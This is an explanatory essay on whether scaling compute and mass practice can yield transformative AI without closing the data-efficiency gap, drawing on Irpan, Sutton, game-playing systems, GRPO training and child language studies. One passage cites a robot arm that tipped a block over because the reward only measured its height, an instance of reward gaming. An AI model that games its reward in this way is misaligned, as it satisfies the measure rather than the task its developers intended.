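# Whether more computing power alone can produce transformative AI

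## What the question means and where it came from

AI systems usually need far more practice and data than people do to learn the same skill. Researchers disagree about whether this must be fixed before AI can transform the economy. Some think faster graphics processors and specialised chips can supply so much practice that the inefficiency stops mattering. On this view, general AI can arrive without better transfer of knowledge between tasks and without systems that learn from fewer examples. There are three main rival views, and which of the four someone accepts affects how soon they should expect such AI and what effect they should expect it to have on jobs.

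A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Waymo and Tesla have needed vastly more driving data for their cars. That data is a form of *experience*, which is whatever a system learns from, such as text, demonstrations, or its own attempts in a real or simulated environment. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run the system, and researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute is different from experience, but it can often produce experience by running a simulator. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The teenager is far more sample-efficient than the cars, partly because of *transfer*, the use of what one learned on one task to learn or perform another. For example, a sixteen-year-old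 doesn't need driving practice to know that a child may be running after a ball that rolls into the road.

The *data gap* is the ratio between the experience an AI system needs to learn a skill and the experience a person needs. It depends heavily on how much of the person's experience one counts. A sixteen-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already been awake for about 93,000 hours, at sixteen hours a day. Counting that whole life instead of just the driving shrinks the ratio by a factor of more than four thousand. Patel counts all sixteen years and still puts the human ahead by a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the driving lessons as a little fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other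 data. Arguments about sample efficiency therefore often become arguments about transfer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses one term for both, on the grounds that poor sample efficiency and poor transfer both make AI weak wherever data is scarce.

*Brute-force experience* is the strategy of leaving the data gap alone and generating far more experience than any person could have.

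*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is defined by ability rather than effect, and roughly means human-level AI across most work. People differ on where AGI begins. Alex Irpan (2024), who has worked on robot learning at Google, requires a system to be at least as good as humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Tim Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats general intelligence as a continuum.

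Either transformative AI or AGI could arrive without the other. A system that fails Irpan's test because it never learns an unfamiliar trade quickly might still do common office work so cheaply that the economy changes enormously. Patel partly leans this way. He thinks the data gap is real and large, but that developers can train very wastefully and still profit because what a model learns once serves billions of sessions. AGI could also exist for some years without transforming the economy, while firms and regulators work out what to do with it. The compute-alone view is easier to defend for transformative AI than for AGI, and many arguments about it are between people who have different targets in mind.

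### Irpan's list of futures

The dispute took its present form in deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule grades it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a large neural network chooses the actions. In the 2010s, researchers mostly trained that network from scratch. Hugging Face's *Language models in RL* names this as a cause of sample inefficiency, which means needing many attempts to learn a task.

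In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) looked at a standard test made up of 57 Atari video games. The best system he cited needed about 18 million frames of play before its median score reached human level. At 60 frames a second that is 83 hours, for games that most people pick up within a few minutes. Irpan then anticipated much of the later argument by asking why we shouldn't just ignore sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a system needs in order to learn. He answered that we can ignore it in games, where experience is easy to generate, but not in most real-world settings.

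Towards the end of the essay, he listed futures he found plausible for the field. Several were research programmes, such as richer learning signals or world models (learned simulators in which a system can practise). Another was labelled "Hardware solves everything". Some people he knew believed that scaling up hardware was the most influential thing anyone could do for AI.

The time it takes to learn a skill equals the experience the learner needs divided by the experience it gets per hour. With a thousand copies of the Atari simulator running at once, 83 hours of play take five minutes. This doesn't narrow the data gap, but as Irpan wrote, "The faster you can run things, the less you care about sample inefficiency."

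He added that speed makes it easier to solve exploration problems by brute force. These are problems where a learner struggles to find any reward at all. Suppose reward comes only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options at each step. Random search succeeds about once in a million tries, which is manageable for a fast simulator but not for a person. Faster hardware helps a lot with short sequences like this but soon falls short as they get longer. Twenty correct choices in a row take about a trillion tries, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle only five more steps in the same time.

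Irpan was sceptical that hardware would fix everything. He didn't argue the point in that paragraph, but the rest of the essay gives reasons for it. Training longer on a badly specified goal can make a system better at the wrong thing. In one block-stacking experiment, researchers rewarded the height of a block's bottom face, and the robot arm learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Mastering one Atari game also didn't make a network good at the next. In 2024, Irpan recalled that the models of 2015 had seemed to him to lack whatever makes intelligence general, and that he had not been convinced more compute would supply it. By 2024 he had mostly changed his mind. His rough estimate of compute's share of the credit for progress towards AGI rose from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024, with the rest going to better algorithms.

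Another entry on the 2018 list is "Transfer learning saves the day". A system that uses knowledge from earlier tasks needs less practice at each new one, so it can learn more on the same hardware. Irpan thought this was "absolutely the future", with two reservations. A system that can't reliably learn the first task has no useful knowledge to transfer to the second, and researchers often can't tell beforehand whether one task will help with another. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue among the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, the test case is an AI that trains on one genre of video game and then very quickly learns another. The three disagreed about a great deal, but all of them would have moved their forecasts to substantially earlier dates if they had seen AI get much better at this.

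### What the Bitter Lesson claims

The most famous text on the compute side, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), appeared a year after Irpan's essay. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. He had repeatedly watched researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes it.

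One of his cases is a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical models that contained much less knowledge of speech and did much more calculation. He tells similar stories about chess, Go and computer vision, and explains them by the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, but it grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Search and learning seem to him to be the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows.

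Sutton's claim compares kinds of method, but people often cite it for something stronger. His essay does not discuss sample efficiency, and he did not claim that the algorithms of 2019 would reach general intelligence if someone ran them on enough chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed, Sutton says "You need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He does not object in principle to giving a system prior knowledge, but he complains that researchers who do so get attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning.

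Sutton thinks large language models fit the lesson in one way and conflict with it in another. They use enormous amounts of computation, as the lesson recommends, but they do so by learning from human text, which is human knowledge and will eventually run out. In a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that pretraining could at least give a system a sensible starting point for learning from its own experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one output right and another wrong, and without a right answer there is nothing for prior knowledge to be about. Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the empirical world behaves.

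His objection is strongest against pretraining alone, because reinforcement learning on top of a language model does supply a standard of success, at least where a program can check the answer. Still, people who favor compute like to quote his essay even though he thinks today's leading method is the wrong place to start.

### Two readings of "compute alone"

Some of the confusion arises because "compute alone" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a system learns every skill from scratch by mass practice, and nothing carries over from one skill to another. On a weak reading, developers scale up today's methods, and any transfer between skills that those methods produce counts as part of what compute achieves. In a 2024 essay, Irpan describes a version of the weak reading as the hypothesis that scaling is enough for AGI. He contrasts it with the hypothesis that scaling will reach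 its limits short of AGI, and that going further will take new ideas far from current methods.

Hardly anyone defends the strict reading. The reinforcement learning researcher David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, probably comes closest. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that it was worth $5 billion and meant to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sonya Huang and Lin, who write as investors in the company in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Even this plan departs from the strict reading, because a single learner that goes from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs can build later skills on earlier ones, which is transfer. The plan also relies on more than chips, since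 powerful reinforcement learning algorithms will drive the system, according to Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*.

The weak reading is credible mostly because of language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and was trained to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could learn a task such as unscrambling anagrams from a few examples in its input, with no further training (researchers call this in-context learning). The pseudonymous writer Gwern stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nobody had designed GPT-3 to do this. The ability came with size and varied data. This is direct evidence that scale can produce transfer, as the weak reading requires. It has almost no bearing on the strict reading, because GPT-3 had also been trained on a large amount of internet text.

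The same goes for reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. In the earlier task with ten choices in a row, if pretraining raises the chance of a correct choice at each step from one in four to one in two, the learner succeeds about once in a thousand tries instead of once in a million, without any new chips. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2025) presents a method based on this idea, in which the language model provides the initial guess about which actions are worth trying. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao wrote that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", and credited a recipe that uses language and reasoning to handle tasks as different as software engineering and competition mathematics. These results leave open what mass practice could do without a pretrained model to start from.

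Irpan had half expected this. His 2018 list of possible futures also included one in which reinforcement learning was only a fine-tuning step, and he later said that starting it from scratch had always been "insane", though useful for comparing methods. But he hadn't foreseen how transfer would arrive. By 2024 the specialised transfer techniques he used to follow had fallen out of use, and large models trained only to predict large amounts of internet text could attempt a wide range of tasks without examples. Two of his rival futures had partly merged, because hardware had made possible the pretraining that produced transfer.

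The weak reading also has a problem, because "today's methods" keep changing. Irpan says he was right about scale but concedes he was wrong about how many ideas it would take to exploit it. One of those ideas was fine-tuning on examples of people's instructions and good responses, which let a model outperform an untuned one more than a hundred times its size. If every new technique counts as one of today's methods as soon as it succeeds, the weak reading can never turn out false. A fair test requires fixing the list of methods first. At the end of 2026, that list would be pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, much of it on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute quickly and reliably.

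There are four main positions on what happens next. The brute-force position is that compute can supply so much experience that transformative AI arrives while the data gap remains. Sutton and others hold that the gap reflects a real defect in how current systems learn, and that general AI requires a better way of learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes a third position, that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that larger models with richer prior learning can close much of the rest. Forethought expects scaling to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers then to find the sample-efficient learning algorithm that people have not found.

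## The case that brute-force experience is enough

The argument for brute-force experience needs four premises:

1. A learner gets better at a skill as it practises, even if it learns very little from each attempt.
2. Chips can produce practice far faster and more cheaply than people can get it.
3. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the trained system without limit.
4. Enough skills learned in this way add up to general ability.

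If all of these hold, an AI system can overtake people without ever learning efficiently. Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because the reading would take far longer than a career, and even a fully trained developer could work on only one project at a time. Needing that much reading matters much less for an AI system, which reads quickly and can run as many copies.

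Without the premise about general ability, the argument still shows that brute-force experience can produce superhuman specialists, perhaps a great many of them, but not that it can produce a system able to do work it wasn't trained for.

### A skill that takes 10,000 years to learn

Suppose a person needs ten years to master a skill and a machine needs 10,000, a 1,000-fold data gap. A developer runs 5,000 simulators, each at 20 times real speed. Together they produce 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 years of practice per calendar year, so the machine gets its 10,000 years in about 37 days. If the machine needs twice as much practice, the developer can wait 73 days or double the number of simulators, so in this example a larger data gap only makes training more expensive.

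Developers reached this rate of practice years ago. OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2, averaged about 250 years of play per day, according to OpenAI (2019). At that rate, 10,000 years takes 40 days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI ran the games at only about half real speed, because it could then run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. At half speed, 5,000 simulators would take four years to produce the 10,000 years of practice. A developer would need 200,000 simulators to finish in 37 days.

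Another problem with the example is that a year of practice spread across many simulators often teaches less than a year in one. The learner plays a batch of games with its current strategy, adjusts the strategy, and plays again. Extra simulators make each batch larger, but the learner must still make its adjustments one after another. When Berner and colleagues made the batches eight times larger, with more hardware to match, early training went only about 2.5 times faster. They suspected that the benefit would grow as the problem became harder.

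The method also needed a constant supply of new games, because reusing old ones saved little. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from ever becoming competent.

### What mass practice achieved in games

DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of each game, started with random moves, and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours, and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. A person who played ten games of chess a day for sixty years would play about 219,000, roughly one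 two-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero's learning method was general, needing almost no changes from one game to the next, but its trained networks were not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess contributed nothing to its shogi.

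Dota 2 is a harder test. Two teams of five play for about 45 minutes, and each side sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, while a chess game usually takes about 80 moves. It played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. Training took about 7 × 10²² operations (770 petaflop/s-days), with up to 1,536 GPUs used just to update the network. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although this includes many games that people abandoned.

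OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, such as methods that divide a long task into subtasks, but concluded that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. An earlier version of its system had lost to professionals in 2018. OpenAI attributed the later victory mainly to eight times more training compute, which is very direct evidence for the brute-force view.

Even so, the skill required less practice than those 45,000 years. The game and the training code changed repeatedly during the ten months, and the team carried the same network through more than twenty revisions. A new network trained from scratch on the final design needed two months and a fifth of the compute, and it beat the original in over 98% of games. Much of the original compute went into working out how to train the system.

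OpenAI Five also played a reduced game. It could use only 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written rules determined what equipment it bought. Some of its skill carried over to new situations, all of them within Dota. It adapted to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, and it could play alongside human teammates even though it had trained only with copies of itself.

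AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, had more help from people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. They then trained twelve agents in a league for 44 days, with 32 TPUs per agent, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. The Register (2019) estimated that renting the chips would have cost about $3.2 million at list prices. A LessWrong author later estimated, from the training speed and the typical time between decisions, that the league had played about 13,300 years of StarCraft.

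Mass practice did badly without the human games. In a smaller version of the experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared agents on a rating scale where a program that never acts scores zero. Agents with full use of the human data scored 1,540, and agents with none scored 149. They explained that an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units is very unlikely to discover through random variation that aircraft are useful. Building aircraft and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and a clumsy attempt makes the agent lose more often. More compute might eventually have got the agents past this, but imitating human games did it with less.

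AlphaStar needed a separate network for each of StarCraft II's three races. A few weeks before its public test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps. The researchers didn't retrain it, and tested it only on the four maps from its training that were still in use.

Games are unusually well suited to this method. Irpan found that in many of its early successes, the system could easily generate experience, play against itself, and earn a clear reward that it couldn't cheat. Much real work lacks these advantages, but mathematics and programming share some of them because a program can often check the answer.

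### How language models practise

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies mass practice to a language model that has already been through pretraining. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, it works like this:

1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem. Each solution is a *rollout*, or one complete attempt. The attempts differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random.
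2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model moves on to another batch of problems.

A common way to make the adjustment is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

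*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Training makes every piece of text in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

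This also helps explain why the method is so wasteful. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The model needs many attempts before the useful steps stand out. Patel notes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

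If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must succeed at least sometimes before practice can help. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If it succeeds once in a million tries, even a group of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance.

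Patel describes the process as a way of making data with compute. A developer uses a lot of compute to search for attempts that pass a check, then trains the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict internet text in pretraining. This description slightly oversimplifies GRPO, which also learns from bad attempts, but it explains why the brute-force view appeals to people who worry that human text will run out. The checker adds information the model didn't have, namely which attempts were good, and more compute produces more attempts to check.

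Patel argues that the model must already have some chance of success for the process to start, so developers need huge amounts of expert work in every field they want it to master. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. The work gives the model a starting point, much as human games did for AlphaStar, and its cost depends on wages as well as chip prices.

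### The scaling hypothesis and Cannell's model

The *scaling hypothesis* is one explanation of why practice at many tasks might produce more than a set of separate skills. In the strong version that Gwern describes, once researchers find one kind of network that works on almost any data, they can simply train larger ones. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Gwern contrasted this with DeepMind's outlook in 2020, which was that compute helps researchers search for the right algorithms, but that researchers still have to invent those algorithms piece by piece.

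The strong version depends on the idea that networks learn the easiest way to get a good score. A network trained on only a few sums can memorise the answers, but memorising sums of every kind would take so much memory that learning to add becomes easier. Gwern points to a similar effect in video games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Playing the original hundreds for longer would not obviously have had the same effect, since the agents could already get by without a general strategy.

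Gwern also explains why this argument for scale was unconvincing for so long. A network that predicted human text perfectly would have to understand a great deal, but that doesn't mean training will ever produce one. Training might require more text than exists, or the network might use its capacity on facts and phrasing and never learn to reason. GPT-3's results persuaded Gwern, who had been highly sceptical of scaling in 2004.

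In 2022 Jacob Cannell put forward a much simpler model, in which ability follows total training compute:

*P* = *C* × *T*

Here *C* is the number of operations a brain or network performs per cycle, *T* is the number of cycles it spends learning, and *P* is the total number of operations. Cannell estimated *P* for a range of animals and AI systems, and found that ranking them by *P* roughly matched their order of intelligence. He put a honey bee at 10¹⁷ operations, a cat at 2 × 10²¹, a raven at 2 × 10²², GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and a human at 10²⁵. He thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that became larger and trained for longer, until language let people build on what earlier generations had learned.

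The formula has no separate term for sample efficiency. A brain that does a lot of calculation on each piece of experience can have the same *P* as a network that does a little calculation on each of many more pieces. If the model is right, the data gap reflects how a system uses its compute, and enough total compute can make up for it.

The game-playing systems are a good test, and they don't fit well. OpenAI Five used 7 × 10²² operations, more than the raven's total. Gwern cites an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came just before AlphaZero, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times the raven's total and about half of GPT-3's. Yet AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks.

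Cannell's partial answer is that generality and performance each take a lot of compute, so a specialist can devote to one skill what an animal spreads over many. This is plausible, but it means that we can't predict how general a system will be from its total compute without also knowing how varied its experience was. Cannell treats compute as a limit on ability, not a guarantee of it. His table includes the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which performed far more operations than any brain and learned nothing. He also accepts that AGI may require some new algorithms, though he expects them to be easier to get than the hardware.

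### Whether separate skills add up

The weakest premise is that enough practice at separate tasks produces general ability. Suppose the economy's work consists of 20,000 tasks, each of which needs its own 10,000 years of practice. The developer with 5,000 fast simulators would need about 2,000 years to train a system on all of them, or 2,000 times as many simulators to do it in one year. The training becomes manageable if practice at one task reduces the practice needed for the next. So with enough tasks, the brute-force approach may depend heavily on this kind of transfer, even though it seems to avoid the need for it.

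Even within a single game like Dota, the number of possible match-ups grows quickly as heroes are added. With 17 heroes, two teams of five can be filled in about 4.9 million ways. If a game lasts 45 minutes, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play comes to roughly 500 million games, enough to meet every match-up about a hundred times. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ match-ups, or some 40 million for every game it played. OpenAI Five would have had to work out how heroes it knew behaved in combinations it had never seen, as human players do.

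The network may have been able to apply some of what it learned in one match-up to others. OpenAI saw very little slowdown in training as the number of heroes rose from 5 to 18, which is hard to explain if the network was learning each match-up separately. With up to 25 heroes, the system reached about the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the championship match. OpenAI hadn't established why. The network may have been too small, the opponents may have been poorly chosen, or the new heroes may have just needed more practice.

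Practice can also produce skills much narrower than they appear. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing against each other. The researchers repeated the training five times, changing only the random starting conditions. The agents in each pair learned to approach and shoot each other, but this behaviour broke down when the researchers matched agents from different runs, because each agent had become good at playing against one particular partner.

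DeepMind got a more encouraging result from a simulated playground called XLand, where it could generate new games automatically. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. The agents could succeed at games they hadn't seen in training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and they experimented when they didn't know what to do. This supports the idea that varied practice leads to general behaviour. However, the new games took place in the same simulated world, so the agents weren't tested on a change as large as moving from Go to accountancy.

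In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, predicts that developers will stop fine-tuning language models on a small number of environments and instead train them across thousands of varied ones. The company expects the resulting models to adapt quickly to new tasks, as GPT-3 did after training on varied text. To get enough tasks, it proposes *replication training*, in which a model reproduces existing software and tests check whether the copy behaves correctly. This could supply the tens of thousands of years of task experience that the company thinks are necessary.

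Mechanize acknowledges that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering work, and that programmers seldom have to copy existing software exactly. The analogy with GPT-3 is also imperfect, because internet text already covered law, cookery, grief and chemistry, while a model trained on a thousand software projects may mostly learn about software. With enough chips, a model can repeat a task many times, but someone still has to supply a variety of tasks, unless AI systems can invent useful new ones themselves.

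Developers could also train models on the tasks that people pay for, without needing much generality. Patel describes this as the AI companies' bet on office work, since training can include the common tasks of an analyst or accountant in advance. How far this could take them towards transformative AI depends on how much valuable work is predictable. Patel thinks this varies widely between jobs, and that software engineers deal every day with problems far from anything in a model's training data.

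## The case that a better way of learning is needed

A software engineer who meets a problem unlike any they have seen usually copes by learning as they go. Critics of the brute-force view think current systems do this badly, and that more chips won't fix it without a different learning algorithm. Patel, despite his optimism about office work, thinks people learn so much more from each piece of data that no amount of scaling could make today's models match them.

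### How large the gap in language is

Patel estimates that frontier models train on close to a million times as much language as a person hears and reads in eighteen years. He assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, which comes to about 210 million words, and he rounds this to 200 million tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a word or a piece of one.) He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion and a million at 200 trillion, so his figure fits the upper part of his range but is twenty times too high for the bottom. The research group Epoch AI puts all public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* (2026).

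Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, count only the 10 to 100 million words a child gets in early childhood. They compare this with training sets of one to ten trillion words, which are 10,000 to a million times as large.

All these ratios compare learners who end up knowing different things. Much of a frontier model's training text goes towards a breadth of knowledge that no person has, covering subjects such as tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar. A fairer test is to give a model as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. In Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 after 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

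Frank and his co-authors tried something similar with recordings from 20 English-speaking families. In their grammar test, a model picks the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-2 averaged 55% after training on one family's speech and 67% after training on all twenty. On tests of meaning and everyday knowledge, it scored between 50% and 51%. However, the twenty transcripts together held only 2.8 million tokens, less than a third of what even a child with little input hears. The models may have failed partly because they got too little speech.

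Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, came much closer to a child's full supply. They recorded family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of the first thousand days of an infant's life, and analysed eight infants, each of whom had between 6 and 27 million words spoken nearby. For each infant they trained a separate network that started with no knowledge of speech:

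1. The network received each day's speech in the order in which the family had spoken it.
2. One part of the network learned to sort the sound into 512 recurring units, using slices of 20 milliseconds.
3. Another part learned to predict which unit would come next.
4. At the end of each day, the network went over speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

The networks learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes (the distinct sounds that make up words) and, with enough recordings, thousands of words. On average, they reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of when the children did. The data gap seems to disappear for this part of language.

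Some of that match in timing comes from the procedure, because the researchers used each child's vocabulary record to tune how often the corresponding network updated, how much it replayed and when its word learning took off. They counted a word as learned once the network had predicted its sounds correctly 15 times, which doesn't require knowing what the word means. The networks also heard clean artificial speech generated from transcripts, and the study didn't test grammar.

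A network that went over each day's speech between one and five times struggled to learn words, and it took 25 to 30 passes for learning to work well. The networks learned from roughly as much speech as a child hears by doing far more calculation on it, so a method that needs less data can require more compute.

The size of the data gap may also depend on the kind of learning. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists several things people do with little experience, such as learning to drive, working out a puzzle's rule from two examples and settling into a new job, and raises the question of whether they are the same skill. If they aren't, a system could close the gap in one and stay far behind people in another.

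### Learning one more skill

One defence of current models is that evolution gave people a head start, and pretraining only makes up for it. Patel doubts this, but argues that it wouldn't settle the matter even if it were true. After pretraining, the model and an educated person both have a rich background to build on, yet the person still needs far less training to add another skill. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but Patel says that a pretrained model does.

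Patel infers that data is driving most of the progress, partly from the market for expert data. Firms such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write up template market research. He also points out that rivals catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can gather training data by querying a public model, but it can't copy the model's architecture or training tricks that way.

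This is a better comparison than counting words from birth, because both learners start with an education. But the number of examples companies buy is a poor measure of how many a model needs. A company with millions of customers wants its model to handle nearly every variant of a task, and might buy a thousand examples when fifty would have produced a competent beginner. Rivals can also catch up by reading published research and hiring each other's staff. A model can sometimes use an unfamiliar programming language after reading the language's manual in its input, with no extra training. Patel's argument depends heavily on whether this counts as learning the language or only as looking things up.

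Patel also gives an example from robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations, and Patel says they still can't use such arms for complex, open-ended work. Since the arm is the same in both cases, the shortfall must be in whatever controls it. The person does, however, start with a lifetime of experience using their own arms.

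### Eighteen years of experience, then thirty hours of driving

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, responds to this objection by agreeing that a fair comparison has to count the teenager's earlier life. He imagines giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch YouTube and read books, followed by thirty hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have used it by now, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

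The weaker part of the argument is its appeal to what somebody would have done. A car company needs a network that fits on the car's computer, so it might have little interest in a method that works only for enormous networks. Byrnes considers and rejects this reply, along with the reply that the experiment would cost too much.

One opponent gave 60% odds that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an algorithm that learns games from relatively little play, could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. The system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware, and far more driving than a teenager needs, but less experience overall. This opponent agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, and mainly doubted that they would be very exotic. Neither debater had a finished experiment as evidence.

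### Why Byrnes and Bouchard reach different conclusions

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to run on surprisingly little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he considered an AGI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He gave 75% odds that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run it at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He gets there by estimating what the brain does:

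1. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second.
2. Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation per crossing, so the brain does the equivalent of at most 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. He thinks a program could manage with perhaps a hundredth of that if it used the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is doing the multiplication.
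4. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he estimates that it has learned no more than about 100 billion bits of information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card.

At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, twenty years of human life take about 6 × 10²² operations. OpenAI Five used slightly more than that to learn one video game. If Byrnes is right, existing chips could be used far better. But his figure is uncertain, and Cannell's estimate of the total for a human, 10²⁵ operations, is about 160 times higher.

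This reasoning hardly depends on the data gap, which Byrnes has said isn't his main reason for expecting low compute requirements. The gap couldn't support the conclusion alone, because a learner might need little data but a great deal of calculation, as the infant-speech networks did on a small scale. Byrnes also has to assume the brain's inborn learning machinery is fairly simple. He thinks a small team could reproduce the important parts by trial and error, whereas others believe evolution filled the brain with fine detail that programmers would struggle to copy. Even if he is right about all this, someone still has to find the algorithm, and estimates of the brain's computing power don't show how long that will take.

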